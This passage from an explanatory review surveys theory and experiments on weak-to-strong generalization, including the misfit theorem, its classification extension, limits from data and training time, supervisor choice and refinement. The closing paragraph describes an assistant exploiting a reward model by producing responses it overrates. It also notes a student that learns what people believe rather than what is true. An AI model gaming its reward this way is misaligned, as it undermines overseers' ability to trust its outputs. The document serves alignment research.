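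In the extreme case, stating the weak label in the prompt reduced average PGR almost to zero. The confidence loss still recovered part of the gap on several tasks.

Burns and colleagues added random errors to real weak labels to make the labels harder to imitate. This noise made the systematic errors harder to see but did not remove them. Students imitated the labels less, especially early in training, but their final performance did not improve.

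In Tao and Li's preference experiment, random errors did more damage than a weak model's errors, probably because a randomly flipped label is as likely to reward a clearly worse response as a slightly worse one. Random errors also need many similar examples to average out. A prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, which may be why randomly corrupted labels did so badly in the prompts used to test internal coherence maximization.

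### Larger students and their supervisors' mistakes

In the main 2023 experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the weak labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other models, at least with limited fine-tuning data, and cite similar observations from knowledge distillation. They expect that, of two students equally good at a task, the better imitator would gain less from naive fine-tuning.

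The finding follows partly from how agreement and accuracy are defined. When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the student is right exactly when it disagrees with the supervisor. Lower agreement on those questions is therefore the same thing as higher accuracy on them, and can't be the cause of it. The two measures can differ in chess, where a student can reject its supervisor's bad move and choose another bad one. The experiments with artificial errors are better evidence that imitation matters, because the researchers changed the errors while keeping the supervisor's accuracy fixed.

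### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise link between disagreement and improvement. Their theorem concerns models that predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. For two sets of predictions f and g, let

D(f, g) = the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs x

Let t be the true values, w the supervisor's predictions and s the student's predictions after training on w. Then D(w, t) is the supervisor's error and D(s, t) is the student's. Charikar and colleagues call D(s, w), the remaining disagreement between student and supervisor, the misfit. Under the theorem's assumptions,

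D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w)

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The ceiling error is zero in this setting, so the student recovers at least 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%, of the gap in squared error.

The proof is geometric, treating each set of predictions as a point and D as the squared distance between points. The sets of predictions that the student could learn to make form a region, and training selects s, the point in that region closest to w. The theorem assumes that t is also in the region and that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

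Now consider the angle at s between the line to w and the line to t. If it were less than 90°, a small step from s toward t would bring the student closer to w, and convexity guarantees that the step would stay inside the region. But s is already the closest point, so the angle must be at least 90°. By Pythagoras, the squares of the two sides that meet at s then add up to no more than the square of the third side:

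D(s, w) + D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t)

Moving D(s, w) to the other side gives the theorem.

A small example shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose two inputs have the same true value, and the student must give both the same answer. The student then learns the average of the two weak labels it is trained on.

| Supervisor's errors on the two inputs | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
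| +0.5 and +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| +0.7 and +0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The three supervisors have the same error, but their students range from no improvement to perfect accuracy. The student reproduces only the error that the two labels share, because it can't represent the difference between them. Similarly, a student whose prompt states the weak label can represent its supervisor's predictions exactly, so the misfit can fall to zero, in which case the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

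The theorem also qualifies the argument that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The argument holds only if the student can represent all the supervisor's mistakes; otherwise, some misfit remains however much data there is.

### What the assumptions exclude

Disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues showed this on artificial data by swapping the two models, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. The misfit between them then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same reversal happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

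Convexity holds if the student predicts a number and training adjusts only a final linear layer. It generally fails if training changes the whole network, as in most of the language experiments, because a single network of the same size usually can't produce the average of two networks' predictions. Charikar and colleagues also ran tests without convexity and found that the relationship still held, at least qualitatively.

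The theorem also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit over all inputs, which rules out limited data and early stopping. A second theorem allows for limited data and for a truth that the student can only approximate. If the best possible student has error ε and there are n weak labels, the upper limit on the student's error rises by terms proportional to √ε and to n^(−1/4). With ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, as large as the whole improvement in the earlier example. The n^(−1/4) term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

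Charikar and colleagues used eight small transformers to supervise a much larger one in predicting lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. With the best supervisor, for example, it was 1.07 instead of at most 0.90. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error was still useful for choosing a supervisor, since the one with the lowest result produced the best student. But this calculation requires the supervisor's true error, and therefore some correct labels.

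### Classification and preferences

Most weak-to-strong tasks ask for a category, and classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to a broad family of measures called Bregman divergences. These include squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability predictions differ. For classification, the result is

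CE(t, s) ≤ CE(t, w) − KL(s ‖ w) + a term proportional to 1/√k

CE is the average cross-entropy of a model's predictions against the true probabilities, and the KL term is the misfit.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the proof requires a student that minimizes KL(s ‖ w), whereas ordinary training minimizes KL(w ‖ s). The proof also requires the set of possible students to be convex. Averaging the probabilities of two linear classifiers generally gives probabilities that no single linear classifier could produce, so the student must be a weighted average of k classifiers. This is why the ImageNet student described earlier has a reversed loss and 100 linear classifiers. With c categories, the extra term grows to √(c/k), and on ImageNet c was 1,000 and k was 100. The theorem therefore gives little support for the ImageNet result.

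The theorem bounds the loss but not the accuracy. A student that raises its probability for a correct answer from 60% to 90% cuts its loss on that item from 0.51 to 0.11 without changing its answer.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the prediction with GPT-2 models on four language datasets. As expected, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement, and the theorem allows this only within its error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the discrepancy to the assumption that the student can represent the truth, since even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. When they treated the best student's predictions as the truth, the misfit and the improvement matched much better.

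In principle, the theorem also applies to preferences, because "which response is better?" is a two-way classification. But a student built this way averages the probabilities of k preference models, and that average generally doesn't correspond to a single score for each response, which ordinary RLHF needs. Empirical support is also missing. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out the preference dataset HH-RLHF because earlier results on it were extremely noisy, with no model apparently better than chance.

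### Limits on data and training time

The misfit theorem takes the student's disagreement with its supervisor as given. Two papers from autumn 2026 derive it from limits on training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) considers a student with no advantage over its supervisor. Both are linear models with the same features and training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The supervisor learns from correct labels with added noise, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on m new inputs.

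The student can still do better, but only if the number of weak labels, m, lies in a certain range. Suppose the models have 1,000 parameters and the student is trained on 200 weak labels. Those labels determine at most 200 independent directions in parameter space, and training leaves the student at zero in the remaining 800. The student does better if the supervisor's errors lie mostly in those 800 directions and the true signal lies mostly in the others. It loses too much of the signal if there are too few labels and reproduces the supervisor's noise if there are too many. The useful range depends on how the inputs vary and how noisy the original labels were, and it can split into two separate intervals.

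Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than its supervisor. The scarcer resource, either weak labels or student features, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. They call this resource the active bottleneck. If labels are the bottleneck, adding too many eventually removes the improvement. If student features are the bottleneck, more labels help. As evidence from real language models, they cite a 2025 distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which additional teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even across a large gap in capacity.

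*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a student limited by its training time. The student and its supervisor each have one layer of fixed random features and one trained layer. The supervisor has a limited number of features, while the student has infinitely many and trains on unlimited weak labels. The student reproduces its supervisor exactly if it trains forever, but if it stops at the right time, it learns the supervisor's signal and little of its error.

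Their main result is that the student's error can't be lower than the square of the supervisor's, when errors are scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.2 can produce a student with an error of 0.04 at best, which would recover 80% of the gap in squared error. With a supervisor error of 0.5, the student can recover at most 50%. Better supervisors also gave higher PGRs on OpenAI's language tests and chess puzzles, although those PGRs are based on accuracy rather than squared error.

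Students can come within a constant factor of this limit when the target has a single level of complexity. A target that mixes simple and complex parts may need a different stopping time for each, so no single stopping time achieves the full improvement. The results strictly concern simplified formulas for the two errors, which Oliveira and Paquette assume describe the actual networks. Their simulations agree closely.

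The best stopping time also depends on the target's complexity and the supervisor's true error, neither of which can be determined without correct labels. OpenAI's language tests had the same problem. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels to choose the stopping point added about 15 points of PGR to naive fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the confidence loss already provides some of the benefit of good stopping.

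### Choosing supervisors by the errors a student inherits

If a student filters out some errors and keeps others, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one to learn from. In the two-input example, a supervisor with errors of +0.9 and −0.9 has an error of 0.81, more than three times the others', yet its student is perfect. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this idea for students that learn a linear function of fixed features. In the main case,

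student's error = floor + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The floor is the student's error when trained on correct labels, so this formula does not assume that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai give an example in which the average supervisor error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A floor of 2 and a supervisor error with parts of 1 and 4 would produce these numbers. The supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling are the same in both situations, but the student's PGR in squared error is (5 − 3) / (5 − 2), or 67%, if it inherits the part of size 1, and −33% if it inherits the part of size 4.

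Methods for combining supervisors usually give more weight to those with smaller errors. Li and Cai prove that this can make the student's avoidable error larger by an arbitrarily large factor than it would be with the best weights. This can happen when a supervisor makes large errors that the student would have filtered out. The method gives that supervisor almost no weight, although the student should rely on it.

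Unlabeled data can't show, in general, whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations in which only the correct labels differ, and every supervisor and every student makes the same predictions in both. The student is worse than its supervisor in one situation (an error of 4.25 against 3.25) and better in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Nobody can tell from the predictions alone whether the student discarded the supervisor's errors or part of the truth. Any rule for deciding without correct labels whether the student has improved must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

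A modest number of correct labels resolves the uncertainty about which supervisor to choose. The number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It does not grow with the number of features the student uses. These results matter for methods such as Jeon and colleagues' RAVEN, which learns to weight supervisors by how well they agree with the student. RAVEN often found the most accurate supervisor, but that may not be the supervisor whose errors the student avoids inheriting. The theory does not cover RAVEN's language experiments or any other full fine-tuning, because it requires the student's predictions to be a linear function of the labels.

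### Transferring a concept through generated text

All of these models produce a number or a category. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory for models that write text. It treats the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as personas, each with its own way of answering. Alignment means selecting the right concept. The weak supervisor uses the right concept but answers less well.

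In their example, the desired concept is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B replies in pirate style that it was John Wayne, but the correct answer is Paul Newman. The student should learn the pirate style without the factual mistake.

The theory represents each concept as a linear function and naive fine-tuning as a compromise between the weak labels and the student's original behavior. Both are biased, so no compromise removes all the error. If η is the strength of the pull toward the original behavior,

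student's error ≥ (1 / (1 + η))² · supervisor's squared bias + (η / (1 + η))² · original model's squared bias

plus another term that is never negative. For squared biases of 0.4 and 0.5 and η = 1, the student's error is at least 0.225, however many weak labels there are.

Somerstep and colleagues contrast this with theories that favor training on weak labels, but the two sides mostly use different standards. A student with an error of 0.225 would still have outperformed a supervisor with an error of 0.4, which is all the misfit theorem guarantees. Somerstep and colleagues want the error to approach zero. They also argue that weak-to-strong generalization requires the student to outperform the same model without weak supervision.

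Their alternative, refinement, puts several weak answers in the untrained strong model's prompt and has it write a new answer to each training question. The student then trains on the new answers. The weak answers only have to identify the concept. Suppose the strong model starts by giving the pirate persona a 1% chance, and each weak answer is 10 times as likely under that persona as under the others. After four answers, the odds are 10,000 to 99, or about 99% for the pirate. The mistake about John Wayne does no harm because it doesn't favor another persona. Yang and colleagues used nearly the same procedure when they put four weak mathematics solutions in Llama 2's prompt, and the theory helps explain why such poor examples worked so well.

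The crucial assumption is that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any of the wrong concepts. This excludes the failure that matters most for oversight, where the student learns "what people believe" instead of "what is true". If the concepts include both, human errors are evidence for "what people believe", and more examples would make the student more likely to learn it.

The experiments with personas fit the theory. The next table shows scores for GPT-4o-mini supervised by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4o assigned the scores on a scale from 1 to 10, and each test has 100 questions.

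| Training method | TruthfulQA: content | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: content | AlpacaEval: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined answers | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Weak answers mixed with the student's own | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

Bootstrapping taught the persona but lowered accuracy. Mixing in the student's own answers, a substitute for the confidence loss, preserved accuracy but taught little of the persona. Refinement did reasonably well at both. In mathematics, training on weak solutions often made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse, while training on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refinement.

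A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), finds that refinement also leaves some error that more training data can't remove. With a fixed number of examples in the prompt, the strong model keeps giving some weight to the wrong concepts, and it has no information about how the supervisor's answers are biased. The earlier guarantee relied on the number of examples growing without limit.

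The follow-up describes an idealized method that does approach the correct answer. It sorts the strong model's outputs into concepts, uses the weak labels only to decide which concept people want, and trains the strong model on its own outputs for that concept. In a small persona test, the method taught the persona's style without reducing accuracy. Somerstep and colleagues do not expect it to be practical for mathematical reasoning, where nobody knows how to sort solutions into suitable concepts.

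### Long solutions and optimized rewards

The follow-up comes closest to covering generated text. It uses hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from one token to the next and determines which tokens are likely. But it predicts a single output after a sequence and assumes that each hidden state has a token that no other state can produce.

One could instead apply the classification theorem to every token of a solution, but it would then cover only how well the student predicts the next token after text from a fixed source. When the student writes a solution itself, each token depends on the ones it has already written, including its mistakes, and the theorem doesn't describe how those mistakes accumulate. Treating each complete solution as one category would make the √(c/k) term useless, because with 50,000 possible tokens there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible solutions of 200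 tokens.

The theories also do not explain why larger students disagree more with their supervisors, as both Burns and colleagues and Mulgund and Pabbaraju found. If a larger student could represent everything that a smaller one can, its best fit to the weak labels would disagree with them no more than the smaller student's. Larger students may have different features from smaller ones, or limited training may keep them from reaching the best fit, but the misfit theorem does not predict either.

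Li and Cai's formula suggests that reward models may have a low PGR because they inherit most of their supervisors' errors. This fits the 2023 finding that reward models kept getting better at predicting weak labels after they had started getting worse at predicting human ones. The formula doesn't explain why preferences should be more vulnerable than science questions, and nobody has measured how much of a supervisor's error a reward model inherits, as the formula defines it.

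None of the theorems guarantees that a reward model will stay accurate during reinforcement learning, because they bound only its average error on a fixed set of inputs. An average squared error of 0.15 could mean small errors everywhere, or perfect scores for 99% of responses and scores that are off by almost 4 points (a squared error of 15) for the other 1%. An assistant trained to maximize the score will write more of the responses that the reward model overrates, so the average squared error on its new responses can approach 15 even though the reward model hasn't changed.
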